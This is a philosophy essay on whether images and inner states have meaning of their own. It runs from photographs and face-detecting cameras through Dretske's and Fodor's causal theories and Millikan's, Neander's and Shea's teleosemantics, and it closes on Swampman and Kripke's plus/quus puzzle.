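The picture depends on the fox, but also on the shape of the lens, the length of the exposure, the dust on the glass and the temperature of the sensor, which produces more stray speckles when it is warm. The picture carries information about all of these, so an engineer could use it to study the lens and ignore the fox. Nothing in the physical process makes the fox the picture's subject.

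Edwin Martin, a critic of Walton, raised a related difficulty. Footprints, seismograms and photographs too blurred to show anything are produced as mechanically as ordinary photographs, but nobody sees an earthquake through a seismogram. Walton doesn't think a mechanical cause is enough for seeing. He holds that to perceive a thing is, in part, to have perceptual experiences that the thing causes. If so, his theory explains how a photograph can put a viewer in touch with its subject, but it doesn't imply that a photograph nobody looks at has any meaning.

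A trace also can't be mistaken, and Grice's natural meaning doesn't allow for error either. If the shutter jams, the black frame is a trace of the jam, not a false report that the night was dark. A photograph of a waxwork Churchill is a trace of the wax. If somebody doctored the MiG photographs, the prints were traces of the doctoring, and the falsehood was in what Walters claimed about them.

When people call a photograph wrong, they are judging it by a standard they supply. Mitchell reports that the US Immigration and Naturalization Service required identity photographs to show the right ear, with the head inside an oval of fixed size, and rejected pictures that broke these rules. The rejected pictures were still no worse as traces of the applicants' faces.

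Finally, the camera makes no use of the trace. After storing the picture of the fox, it goes on just as it would have after photographing a badger. A tree makes no use of its record of rainfall either. Each ring's wood helps hold the tree up, but the tree doesn't respond to the link between a ring's width and the weather in the year it grew.

A defender of the trace can look for a rule that selects one of the many causes, and can deny that a thing needs a user to have content. The reply about error is harder to dismiss, because the picture of the fox is only a natural sign unless it can be inaccurate.

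### The camera, the focusing camera and the eye

In a simple digital camera with a fixed lens, circuits turn the light at each point of the sensor into a number and store the numbers on a card. If the picture shows a fox, no part of the camera behaves differently because of it. The picture has no meaning for the camera, though it may mean a great deal to the camera's owner.

Suppose the camera has a face detector. In one common design, a program moves a small window across the image and compares the brightness of neighbouring patches, since the area around the eyes is usually darker than the cheeks. If the contents of a window pass enough of these comparisons, the program stores the window's position. The camera then moves its lens until the contrast between neighbouring pixels at that position peaks, which is roughly where the face is sharpest.

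A pattern in the image now affects what the camera does next. The detector also makes one reading of the bytes special, because it adds and compares them as numbers and never handles them as text. But if anything here has content for the camera, it is the stored position, not the picture. We might express that content as "there is a face at the upper left." The photograph saved on the card is still only for people to look at.

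The stored position also looks as if it could be wrong. Face detectors sometimes respond to wall sockets, whose holes can resemble eyes and a mouth. Suppose a museum buys the same model of camera to photograph its masks. The museum's photographer counts focusing on a mask as a success, while a wedding photographer whose camera focuses on a mask behind the bride counts it as an error, although the two detectors are working in the same way. The drinks machine's mistakes likewise depended on its owners. The stored position moves the lens whether or not anyone interprets it, but it seems to mean "face", rather than "face or mask", only because of what people want from the camera.

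Like a camera, a mouse's eye has a lens that casts an upside-down image onto a light-sensitive surface, the retina. No viewer inside the mouse looks at this image, and if one did, we would still have to explain what images meant to that viewer. By itself, the image on the retina is only another trace. But cells in the retina and brain respond to particular patterns in it, and a mouse will often freeze or run for shelter when a dark patch expands overhead. Experimenters can produce the same response with a growing disc on a screen.

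A mouse wastes effort if it runs from the disc and may die if it ignores a real hawk. These consequences don't depend on what a zoologist thinks, and the mouse's need to avoid hawks doesn't come from anyone's plans for it. Even if nobody were there to interpret the mouse's state, running from the disc would still seem to be a mistake. The case for intrinsic meaning is therefore stronger for the mouse's state than for the camera's.

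The difficulty about many causes remains, because the mouse's state might be about a hawk, any predator, or just an expanding dark patch. If it is about a dark patch, the mouse that runs from the disc has made no mistake about what is there, even though running was useless.

Whether an image means something to a system depends on what meaning requires beyond a trace. If a trace is enough, even the simplest camera qualifies, but then we have to explain how its picture could be wrong. If the system must also use the trace to guide what it does, the face detector is the first candidate. If it must also have something at stake that doesn't come from its owners, the mouse is the first clear case.

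We can try to separate using an image from having something at stake by changing the camera again. Suppose it runs on solar power and turns its panel towards the brightest part of each image. If it turns towards a white wall instead of the sun, its battery runs down and it stops, whether or not anybody wanted it to keep running. But it isn't obvious that stopping is bad *for the camera*, any more than coming to rest is bad for a rolling stone. Unlike the camera, the mouse feeds itself and heals its wounds, and it exists partly because its ancestors escaped from predators. Anyone who thinks these facts give the mouse's states a meaning of their own must explain how they set a standard of correctness. Otherwise, either something else in the mouse, such as consciousness, sets that standard, or its states have no more meaning of their own than the camera's.

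## Content from causes: when a state indicates something

In the 1970s and 1980s several philosophers, some of them at the University of Wisconsin, tried to explain thought in terms of causal links like the one between a tree ring and the rainfall in the year it grew. They wanted to explain what makes a brain state about cows without appealing to an interpreter or any other notion that already involves meaning. Dennis Stampe published an early theory of this kind in 1977, and Fred Dretske developed a more detailed one in a 1981 book.

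In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) argues that an account of information can't begin by assuming interpreters, because we want to explain what interpreting is and why people can do it and television sets can't. He therefore rejects the common view that information is something conscious agents impose on otherwise meaningless events.

### Dretske's definition

Dretske starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures amounts of information. A throw of a fair die has six equally likely outcomes, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. That figure is the same whichever face comes up. Dretske wants to capture what a particular signal tells us, and he proposes that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when two conditions hold:

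- P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1
- P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities.

For a fuel gauge, *r* is the needle's pointing to half, *s* is the tank, and *F* is being half full. If the gauge is working, the needle points to half only when the tank is half full, so the first probability is 1. A driver who hasn't looked at the gauge can't be sure how much fuel she has, so the second probability is less than 1. If she knows that the tank holds fifty litres, the needle also carries the information that about twenty-five are left. But the needle would carry information about the tank even if there were no driver, and so no *k*.

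Dretske has several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A photocopy might make it 0.91 probable that the original contained a certain word, and a copy of that copy might make it 0.91 probable that the first copy did. The second copy might then make it only about 0.83 probable (0.91 × 0.91) that the original did, so it would not carry that information, even though each copy met the threshold for the page it was made from.

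The link between a state and what it indicates must also be lawful. If two rooms both happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because its reading would stay the same if the other room cooled.

One objection is that nothing ever reaches a probability of 1, since floats stick and wires break. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), argues that some errors will persist whatever we do, and that a theory of observation should treat them as irreducibly probabilistic. Dretske replies that we measure information against stable background conditions, which he calls channel conditions, and ignore the possibility of their changing. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air.

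He admits that what we hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This is awkward for a theory meant to do without readers. If we hold the wiring fixed, the needle carries information about the fuel. But a mechanic who knows that the tank is half full can use the same needle to check the wiring. Dretske could reply that in most cars the wiring is stable and the fuel level varies, whatever anyone is interested in.

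### The disjunction problem

Dretske defines information so that it can't be false. When a fuel gauge sticks at half, the needle carries no information about the tank. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries.

Suppose a farmer has a type of brain state, which we can call COW, that usually occurs when she sees a cow. One dark night a horse triggers COW, and we want to say that she has mistaken the horse for a cow. Suppose also that cows trigger 95 of every 100 occurrences of COW, and horses on dark nights trigger the other five. Given COW, the probability that there is a cow is only 0.95, but the probability that there is a cow or a horse on a dark night is 1. By Dretske's definition, COW therefore carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse on a dark night. If that is also what COW means, the farmer made no mistake when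 she saw the horse.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave this difficulty its best-known form. It is called the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or". Any cause we would like to count as producing an error can instead be counted as one more alternative in the state's content. A causal theorist therefore needs a way to separate the causes that determine what a state means from those that only trigger it.

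### The learning period

Dretske's solution is that only what happens while someone is learning determines what a state means. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects her until she has a state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers this state and she says "bird", her belief is false, because the state developed to carry information about birds. Dretske compares the state to the blue ink on a map, which means water even where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land.

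He also explains why a child who learns about water doesn't acquire the concept of oxygen instead, although every sample of water contains oxygen. If she doesn't respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen, as she does to water, she has not become sensitive to oxygen.

Fodor objects that people never stop learning to use a symbol at one moment and begin using it in earnest. He also objects that the theory can't explain how an innate state could be false. His main objection is that the learning period doesn't remove the unwanted alternative. Suppose the farmer learned about cows as a girl, in daylight, and met no horses during her lessons. If a horse had appeared on a dark night, it would have triggered COW then too. Dretske's notion of information depends on what would happen, as well as on what actually happens. So her lessons linked COW to cows *or* horses on dark nights.

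Dretske could reply that her teacher would have corrected her. But then COW means cow because of what the teacher intended to teach, and its meaning is derivative, like a word's. Correction might also happen without a teacher, as when a bird gets sick after eating a certain butterfly. Dretske later took a view of this kind. As Stich describes it, conditioning makes an internal state cause a movement because of what the state indicates, and this gives the state the function of indicating it. On this view, information alone no longer determines content.

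Cohen's *Information and Content* reports another counterexample, due to Barry Loewer. A child might learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. While she is learning, her use of the word carries information about pictures of aardvarks, but she can still come to use it for the animals.

### Ideal conditions

Another proposal is that a state means whatever would cause it under ideal conditions. In good light and at close range, only cows would trigger COW, so COW would be mistaken when a horse triggers it on a dark night.

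But the ideal conditions for a state depend on what it means. Cohen points out that people need a microscope to recognise a paramecium, a single-celled organism, but can't recognise an aardvark through one. A person's other beliefs matter too. Someone who thinks aardvarks are too small to see will not think "aardvark" when one walks into the room. So it seems we can't list the ideal conditions for a state without mentioning its content or the content of other beliefs.

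We might instead appeal to normal conditions, which are easy to identify for instruments. If a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we know the reading is wrong because, as Fodor observes, we know what voltmeters are for. Likewise, we know that a thermometer is for measuring air temperature. Fodor contrasts the thermometer with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. We could treat his body temperature as a normal condition and say that the coin represents the air temperature, or do the reverse, since nothing about the coin favours either choice.

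Even if COW means cow in daylight, it doesn't follow that it means cow at night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that we could just as well assign it one meaning in good light and another in bad. Good light also doesn't rule out some other causes of COW. The question "What animal goes 'moo'?" may trigger COW at noon, but COW doesn't mean that question.

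### Asymmetric dependence

In 1987 Fodor proposed comparing the causal links themselves. Horses on dark nights trigger COW only because the farmer takes them for cows. If cows didn't trigger COW, such horses wouldn't either. But if she learned to recognise horses in the dark, cows would still trigger COW. The horse link depends on the cow link, and not the reverse. Cohen gives the fuller version that Fodor published in 1990, on which COW means cow if:

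1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. Cows have actually caused some occurrences of COW.
3. If anything else actually causes COW, its doing so depends asymmetrically on cows' causing COW.

Fodor means these dependencies to hold at a given time, whatever the state's history, so his account can handle the case of the child who learned about aardvarks from pictures. Once she has the state AARDVARK, pictures trigger it only because aardvarks would.

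In *Covariance II*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Robert Cummins questions whether there is any asymmetry. His example is a person who confuses shrews with mice. Both animals have a mousey look, and that look triggers the state MOUSE in that person. These links could break in three places: between mice and the look, between shrews and the look, or between the look and MOUSE.

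| What changes | Do mice still cause MOUSE? | Do shrews still cause MOUSE? |
|---|---|---|
| Mice stop looking mousey | No | Yes |
| Shrews stop looking mousey | Yes | No |
| Mousey looks stop causing MOUSE | No | No |

Fodor needs the shrew link to depend on the mouse link, so he must imagine the mouse link breaking as in the third row. He also needs the mouse link not to depend on the shrew link, so he must imagine the shrew link breaking as in the second row. Cummins concedes that Fodor could stipulate this and that he himself has no decisive reply. But he finds it hard to believe that MOUSE means mouse because of such a contrived pair of conditions.

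He also describes a girl named Broomhilda, whose tribe needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that she learns to catch them by practising on shrews, and she wouldn't recognise a mouse if she saw one. Shrews trigger her state only because the tribe wants mice, and mice would trigger it only because she practised on shrews. Neither link is more basic than the other, yet her state means mouse. A defender of Fodor could reply that these links are facts about how she learned. Another possible reply is that the state's meaning comes partly from the tribe's purposes, in which case it may not be a good example of unborrowed content.

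Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raise a problem that seems harder to avoid. COW is presumably some pattern of activity in neurons, and an electrode could produce it even if cows couldn't. Condition 3 doesn't cover electrodes that nobody has used. But if a surgeon used one to produce COW in the farmer's brain, COW would no longer satisfy the condition, although it would surely still mean cow.

Several critics, including Adams and Aizawa, also ask *why* a horse's effect on these neurons should depend on a cow's. The natural answer is that COW means cow and the farmer takes the horse for a cow. But this answer is circular for Fodor, because he wanted the dependence to explain the meaning. He replies that he is giving only sufficient conditions, which show how a physical state *could* have content. That protects his theory from some counterexamples, but it doesn't explain where the content of human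 thoughts comes from.

### The distance problem

When the farmer correctly recognises a cow, COW still has many causes. Light from the cow forms patterns on the farmer's retinas, and nerves carry signals from there to her brain. A causal theorist must solve the distance problem, which is to explain why COW means the cow rather than the light or the retinal pattern.

Asymmetric dependence seems to give COW the wrong meaning. Suppose cows can trigger COW only by producing a single retinal pattern. If that pattern stopped triggering COW, cows would stop too. But if somebody painted every cow so that it no longer produced the pattern, the pattern would still trigger COW. The cow link therefore depends on the pattern link but not the reverse, so the theory implies that COW means the pattern rather than cows.

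In reality a cow can produce many patterns, as well as sounds and smells. If one pattern stops triggering COW, the others still can, so no single pattern's link to COW is basic. But the link from cows to COW isn't basic either, because the patterns could all still trigger COW if cows came to look different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may then be no basic link, in which case Fodor's conditions assign COW no content.

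Dretske suggests a better, though incomplete, answer when he notes that very different sensory inputs can lead to the same belief and that they share the information they carry. A side view of a cow, a rear view and a moo can all trigger COW, so COW can carry the information that a cow is nearby without carrying the information that any particular pattern has reached the eyes. But COW could still indicate a long disjunction, that one or another of all these patterns and sounds has reached the senses. COW correlates with that disjunction at least as well as it does with cows, and better if films of cows also trigger it.

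Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, from 1999, excludes such disjunctions by allowing a state to refer only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. A state refers to the kind whose members trigger it in the largest share of encounters. In one example, members of one kind trigger a state in four of six encounters, members of a second in three of three, and members of a third in one of four. The state refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more times. So if horses triggered COW only on dark nights, they would not be part of what COW means.

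The theory applies only to thoughts about natural kinds, so it doesn't explain thoughts about chairs. It may also be wrong about some of the thoughts it does cover. The encyclopedia suggests that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think of pigs more reliably than a real pig does. If questions count as a natural kind, her state PIG would refer to the question.

### Twin Earth and what lies outside the thinker

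Causal theories can explain why Putnam's inhabitants of Earth and Twin Earth have different thoughts. Suppose a woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth both have the state WATER. Earth has no XYZ to trigger the state, so, errors aside, WATER carries the information that H₂O is present there, whereas on Twin Earth it carries the information that XYZ is present. Externalism about content is the view that content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

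On a causal theory, this content depends on the liquid, not on how anyone interprets the thinker. If the two liquids had always been swapped, while everyone said exactly what they say now, the contents of the two women's thoughts would be swapped too.

The theories give stranger results when a planet has both liquids. Fodor reports Dretske's view of a case where someone on such a planet has learned the concept of water only from XYZ. Because H₂O would have triggered the same state, Dretske says she believes of a sample that it is either H₂O or XYZ.

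Jade is a real example of two substances, the minerals jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. For someone who can't distinguish them, if either mineral stopped triggering the concept JADE, the other would too. Neither link depends asymmetrically on the other, so by Fodor's conditions JADE means neither jadeite nor nephrite. It doesn't mean jade in general either, because that link and the other two would all break together. This is a problem for Fodor's theory, but not for externalism, which doesn't depend on any particular account of the causal link.

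### Whether causal links make meaning too cheap

Smoke depends on fire, and starlight on the star's chemistry. If this kind of dependence were enough for meaning, almost everything would mean something.

Dretske accepts part of this conclusion. He thinks voltmeters and radios have states with "traces of mentality", but he requires more for belief. To have a belief, a system must pick out one piece of information and discard the rest. Someone who glances round a room may see 28 people, but she doesn't believe there are 28 if she hasn't counted. Similarly, a program that recognises the letter A must ignore its size and colour. By this standard a simple camera recognises nothing, but a face detector comes closer, since it keeps the position of the face and ignores most other details. The standard still doesn't explain why the detector is making a mistake when it responds to a mask.

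In 1984, Fodor held that tree rings represent a tree's age only because of an observer's interests, and that only things with a natural purpose represent anything without an observer.

Eric Thomson gives another reply in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog discussion that Gualtiero began. Thomson says that nobody ever thought information was sufficient for content, because if it were, thermostats would think. He regards it as one necessary ingredient. This answers the objection, but then something other than information must distinguish a thinker from a thermostat.

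Causal links also fail to distinguish some contents that seem different. Wherever there is a cow, there is also an undetached part of a cow, such as a leg still joined to the rest. This adapts an example about rabbits from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. No possible situation contains one without the other, so comparing what would happen in different situations can't show which of them COW means. Cohen shows the problem is even worse for Dretske, who says a state's content is the most specific information it carries. The information that there is a cow and the information that there is an undetached cow part each include the other, so neither is the most specific and neither can be the content.

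In other cases there are too few causes rather than too many. Unicorns don't exist, so they can't cause thoughts, though Fodor could treat UNICORN as a compound of simpler states, such as HORSE and HORN. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that our experiences of colour may all be mistaken. Perhaps tomatoes reflect light in a certain way but aren't red. Our experience of them would then be wrong in the same way every time. Causal theories have difficulty allowing for this because they tend to treat whatever reliably causes a state as its content.

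Cohen concludes that no informational theory has yet met all the requirements, although this doesn't show that none can. The encyclopedia likewise says there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that determine content from the rest. In the blog discussion, Frances Egan doubts that minor changes will help. Thomson is more hopeful, because neuroscientists regularly measure information to study how accurately brains represent things. Dan Ryder, who has developed a causal theory of his own, thinks a bigger change can solve Quine's problem. He says that a visual system tracks whole objects because natural selection favoured it for doing so, and that the best explanation of its success mentions objects rather than their undetached parts. His answer depends on what the visual system is *supposed* to do, which we can't learn from correlations alone.

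## Content from function and behaviour: what a state is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping, unlike the noise, kept the animal's ancestors alive. On the usual account, a thing's function is the effect for which natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, preserved earlier things of its type. Unlike a correlation, a function of this kind sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

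Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content by such functions. It includes Dretske's later view, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating and is wrong when it fails to indicate it. In 1986 he illustrated a difficulty for this view with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north, which steers them down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into water where the oxygen kills them. The tiny magnets have then misrepresented where the oxygen-free mud is if their function is to indicate it, but they have misrepresented nothing if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north.

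### Producers and consumers

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose first book on the subject appeared in 1984, explains a state's content by how the rest of the system responds to it. In her theory, every representation passes from a *producer*, which makes it, to a *consumer*, which responds to it. Selection or learning has shaped the producer and consumer to work together, and they can be two animals or two parts of one animal.

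In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau illustrates the scheme with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. Vervets run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the dangers the responses help the monkeys avoid.

We can find the content of a call in two steps. First we ask which past effects of the consumer's response explain why the response still exists. Running into trees saved vervets from predators. Then we ask what had to be true on those occasions for the response to work in its normal way. There had to be a leopard nearby, so the call means that a leopard is nearby.

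Something can be "Normal" in this sense and still be rare. Setting out Millikan's view in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, Hutto explains that sperm tails are for reaching an egg, even though very few sperm ever do. Similarly, nine out of ten leopard calls could be false alarms, and the call would still mean "leopard" if the one correct call in ten explained why vervets go on responding to it.

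The theory also applies to the mouse that runs from an expanding disc on a screen. Mice kept this response because some expanding dark patches were predators. The mouse's state therefore means that a predator is overhead, which is false when the disc triggers it. The distance problem has a similar answer. The state is about the predator rather than the light or the retinal pattern, because the predator was the danger to mice.

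Millikan adds that representations belong to systems in which a rule pairs each representation with a condition. When a honeybee dances to direct other bees to nectar, the length and direction of its run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. A dance can therefore have content even if no bee has danced exactly that way before.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have argued most about the frog, which darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a state, and the mechanism that moves its tongue consumes that state. Frogs kept this mechanism because it fed them, which it did only when there was food in front of them. Millikan concludes that the state means that there is frog food here now.

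Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, holds that a sensory state represents whatever selection favoured the sensory system for responding to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. They do respond to size, darkness and movement, so for Neander the frog's visual state means that there is something small, dark and moving. Manolo Martínez argues that the state refers to the natural kind that explains why such things are often nutritious, which gives a content like "fly". Which events count as errors depends on whether the state means "something nutritious", "something small, dark and moving" or "fly".

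| What sets off the frog's state | "Frog food" | "Fly" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle flying past | Correct | Error | Correct |
| A dark pellet that someone flicks past | Error | Error | Correct |
| A person's hand, if the frog has brain damage | Error | Error | Error |

Fodor argued that an appeal to function can't settle what the frog's detector represents. Suppose that all flies where the frog lives are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. Snapping at flies would then have been exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us. Even if some small dark things aren't flies, a difficulty remains, because selection favoured a chain of effects. The detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog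 catch them, eat and survive.

Millikan and Neander each have a reason for choosing one link in this chain, but both choices have awkward results. Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that they enjoy and that red things trigger. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. Millikan's theory therefore implies that the state means "fewer snorf this way". But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf to get near a red flag.

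On Neander's theory, the kimu's state means "red", which seems more natural. Millikan accepts her own theory's result and replies that a state can represent something other than the properties that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent that there is food in a certain direction, because being nutritious is invisible. Neander's theory would also have trouble with thoughts about tomorrow, since tomorrow cannot have caused them, but she offers it only for sensory states.

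In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander discusses the toad, which snaps at things that move like worms. A strip of cardboard moving lengthwise can set off the relevant cells in its brain, but a stunned cricket moving sideways normally doesn't. A scientist who wants to know how toads pick out their targets will care most about shape and movement, while one who wants to know why toads have these cells will care more about nutrition. But if the right content depended on which scientist was asking, the toad's brain state would have no definite content of its own.

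Karl Bergman responds that the content of the frog's state is somewhat indeterminate, much as "bald" is vague. This seems reasonable, since content can be imprecise without depending on a reader. In all three columns of the table, the fly is correct and the hand is an error, regardless of anyone's interests.

### Tasks and correlations

Millikan's scheme is hard to apply to brains, where signals often travel in loops and it may be unclear which part is the consumer. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, therefore offers an account that needs no separate consumer. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and tries to explain only the simpler states that psychologists and neuroscientists study.

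The account starts from what Shea calls *task functions*. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system produces it robustly, that is, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Second, either someone designed the system to produce it, or its past effects help explain why the system produces it now. Past effects count if natural selection favoured the outcome, if the system learned it from feedback, or if it helped an organism stay alive.

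The next part is a relation between inner states and the world that the system can use. The simplest is a correlation. Dretske required a state to make a condition certain. Shea requires only that the state raise or lower the condition's probability, and for a single reason throughout some region. Suppose a shade of green on meat indicates harmful bacteria, and by coincidence the same shade on leaves indicates a plant poison. Someone who avoids green leaves because green meat made her ill is right only by accident.

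A state correlates with many things, and Shea holds that its content comes from the correlation that directly explains how the system performs its task. His example is a robot that travels along a line to a power source, say 10 metres from the start. An inner state *r* correlates with the robot's position, another state *t* is fixed at 10, and the robot's speed depends on *t* − *r*. At 4 metres the difference is 6, so the robot drives forward. At 10 metres the difference is 0, so it stops and recharges. If a fault makes *r* 2 too high, the robot stops at 8 metres and gets no power.

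The value of *r* might also correlate with how bright the room is at each point, but that wouldn't explain how the robot finds the power source. So *r* represents position, and the robot stops in the wrong place because *r* misrepresents where it is.

Some critics think that Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both cold and darkness counts as producing an outcome robustly, though only just. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects instead that Shea compares explanations that mention content with only one alternative, explanations that trace one local cause after another. She says he neglects others, such as dynamical systems theory, which describes how a whole system changes over time without mentioning representations. In her view, he shows that it can be useful to *describe* inner states as having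 content, but he takes for granted that they really have it.

Shea can reply that the facts about the robot's past and its present correlations don't depend on whether anyone finds it useful to describe them. But Salay doubts that those facts amount to content, and this reply doesn't show that they do.

### Place cells and the problem of too many mappings

On a map, distances between marks correspond to distances between towns. Shea calls this a structural correspondence. More exactly, a relation *V* between vehicles corresponds to a relation *H* between things in the world if some function *f* pairs each vehicle with a thing so that, for any two vehicles:

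*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

Critics usually complain that such correspondences are too easy to find. We can pair any four pebbles with any four towns and define *V* as the relation that two pebbles have when their towns are within 100 kilometres of each other. The pebbles then correspond perfectly to the towns. As Shea remarks, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded in this way to the settlements and mountains of India before the Survey of India mapped them.

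Shea answers the complaint with the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of its brain. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place. The layout of the cells in the brain doesn't match the layout of the places, but cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat rests, its place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken or is about to take. Current evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan, and Shea supposes that a rat picks a short route by picking a short sequence.

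Unlike the pebbles' correspondence, this one involves links that the rest of the rat's brain is sensitive to and a relation, nearness, that matters to the rat's task of reaching food. If the links between the cells changed, so would the rat's route. Shea calls a correspondence that meets both conditions *exploitable*. It gives rise to content if it also directly explains how the system performs its task. When one place cell activates another, this represents that the two corresponding places are close together.

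We could pair the rat's place cells with towns in India, but that pairing plays no part in how the rat finds food. The complaint is correct about how many mappings exist, but it doesn't show that the rat uses them all. Even an obvious correspondence can go unused. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the vervets' calls for these three animals that corresponds to height. But vervets respond to each call separately, not to any relation between the calls, so the calls don't represent height.

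Artiga (2026) doubts that the idea of structural representation, however interpreted, can do what recent philosophers expect of it. In Shea's account, we need both the correspondence and the rat's use of the sequences to explain why the rat succeeds. If cells for distant places activated one another, the rat could use the sequences in the same way but would take bad routes.

### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by pure chance. Swampman talks to Davidson's friends, and none of them notices a difference. But nothing in him has a history of selection, so on standard teleological theories none of his states has a function or content. They imply that he has no beliefs about philosophy and doesn't recognise anyone, which many people find incredible.

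Millikan and Neander think the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is mistaken. In 1700 it was natural to think there could be water without H₂O, but if water is H₂O, that was never possible. In the same way, content may turn out to depend on history, as being someone's offspring does. Papineau suggests instead that teleosemantics describes only what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte replies that if Swampman could have thoughts at all, having a thought can't simply *be* having a state with a certain history.

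Bence Nanay avoids the problem by removing history from the definition of function. He defines a trait's function, roughly, as what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Shea objects that almost anything would be beneficial in some circumstances, and that a future benefit can't explain what an animal does now.

Shea prefers to shorten the history that content requires. He imagines two newly formed swamp monkeys. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea thinks that at first neither is really right or wrong. Once reaching has fed the first monkey and feedback has reinforced the behaviour, a miss counts as a failure. Shea doesn't apply this to a swamp human's conscious thoughts, which might have content from the start.

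The obvious reply is that the second monkey is hungry and misses the grape the first time. Shea argues against this by considering what happens when such a creature changes. Suppose a random event makes the first monkey start reaching to the right. If only its present tendencies mattered, we would have to say that it now succeeds at a new task, rather than that it fails at the old one. Its history lets us call the change a fault, although one could also try to base the standard for failure on the monkey's hunger.

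Even if content depends on history, it can still be intrinsic in the relevant sense, because we test for intrinsic meaning by imagining a thing without its readers but with the same past. Dennett objects separately that meaning which comes from evolution is itself derivative.

### Machines with functions of their own

The functions of most machines come from people. Shea includes design among the sources of task functions, but says it can't explain underived content, because what a machine is designed to do depends on its designer's thoughts. The face detector that mistakes a mask for a face gets its function from its designer in this way.

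A machine could also acquire a function by learning. In another version of Shea's robot, *t* occasionally changes at random until the robot happens to reach the power source, where recharging fixes *t* at its current value. From then on, the robot returns to the power source because doing so worked before. Shea also imagines an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembling a similar machine by chance. This machine has no designer, but after it has recharged a few times, its inner states can represent its location correctly or incorrectly.

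A learned function of this kind passes the test for intrinsic meaning. If the robot's builders had meant it as a toy, but its physical history had been the same, recharging would still explain why it returns to the power source.

Self-maintenance is a less promising source of functions. Shea holds that helping a system survive gives it functions only if the system is an organism, which maintains a boundary and continually rebuilds itself. Without that restriction, a gas hose would have the function of leaking if the leak persisted by poisoning everyone who came to mend it. The restriction also excludes the solar-powered camera that turns towards the sun, since it is not an organism. Shea says that regular recharging would be enough to give his robot a task function even if it learned nothing, but this is hard to reconcile with his restriction.

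Learning is a harder case when people supply the feedback, because the learned function might be borrowed from them. Shea says that a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile has acquired a function of her own, although the parent supplied the smiles. The same reasoning applies if the face detector adjusts itself whenever the photographer presses a button to reject a picture. The button presses shape the detector whatever the photographer is thinking, so its function need not be borrowed from the photographer.

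Those presses, however, settle only the cases that came up, so Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period applies here too. If the camera was never shown a mask, the detector's function could be to find faces alone or both faces and masks.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised this difficulty for human thought in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic says that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she meant *quus*, which Kripke defines like this:

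- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if either heap has 57 or more things.

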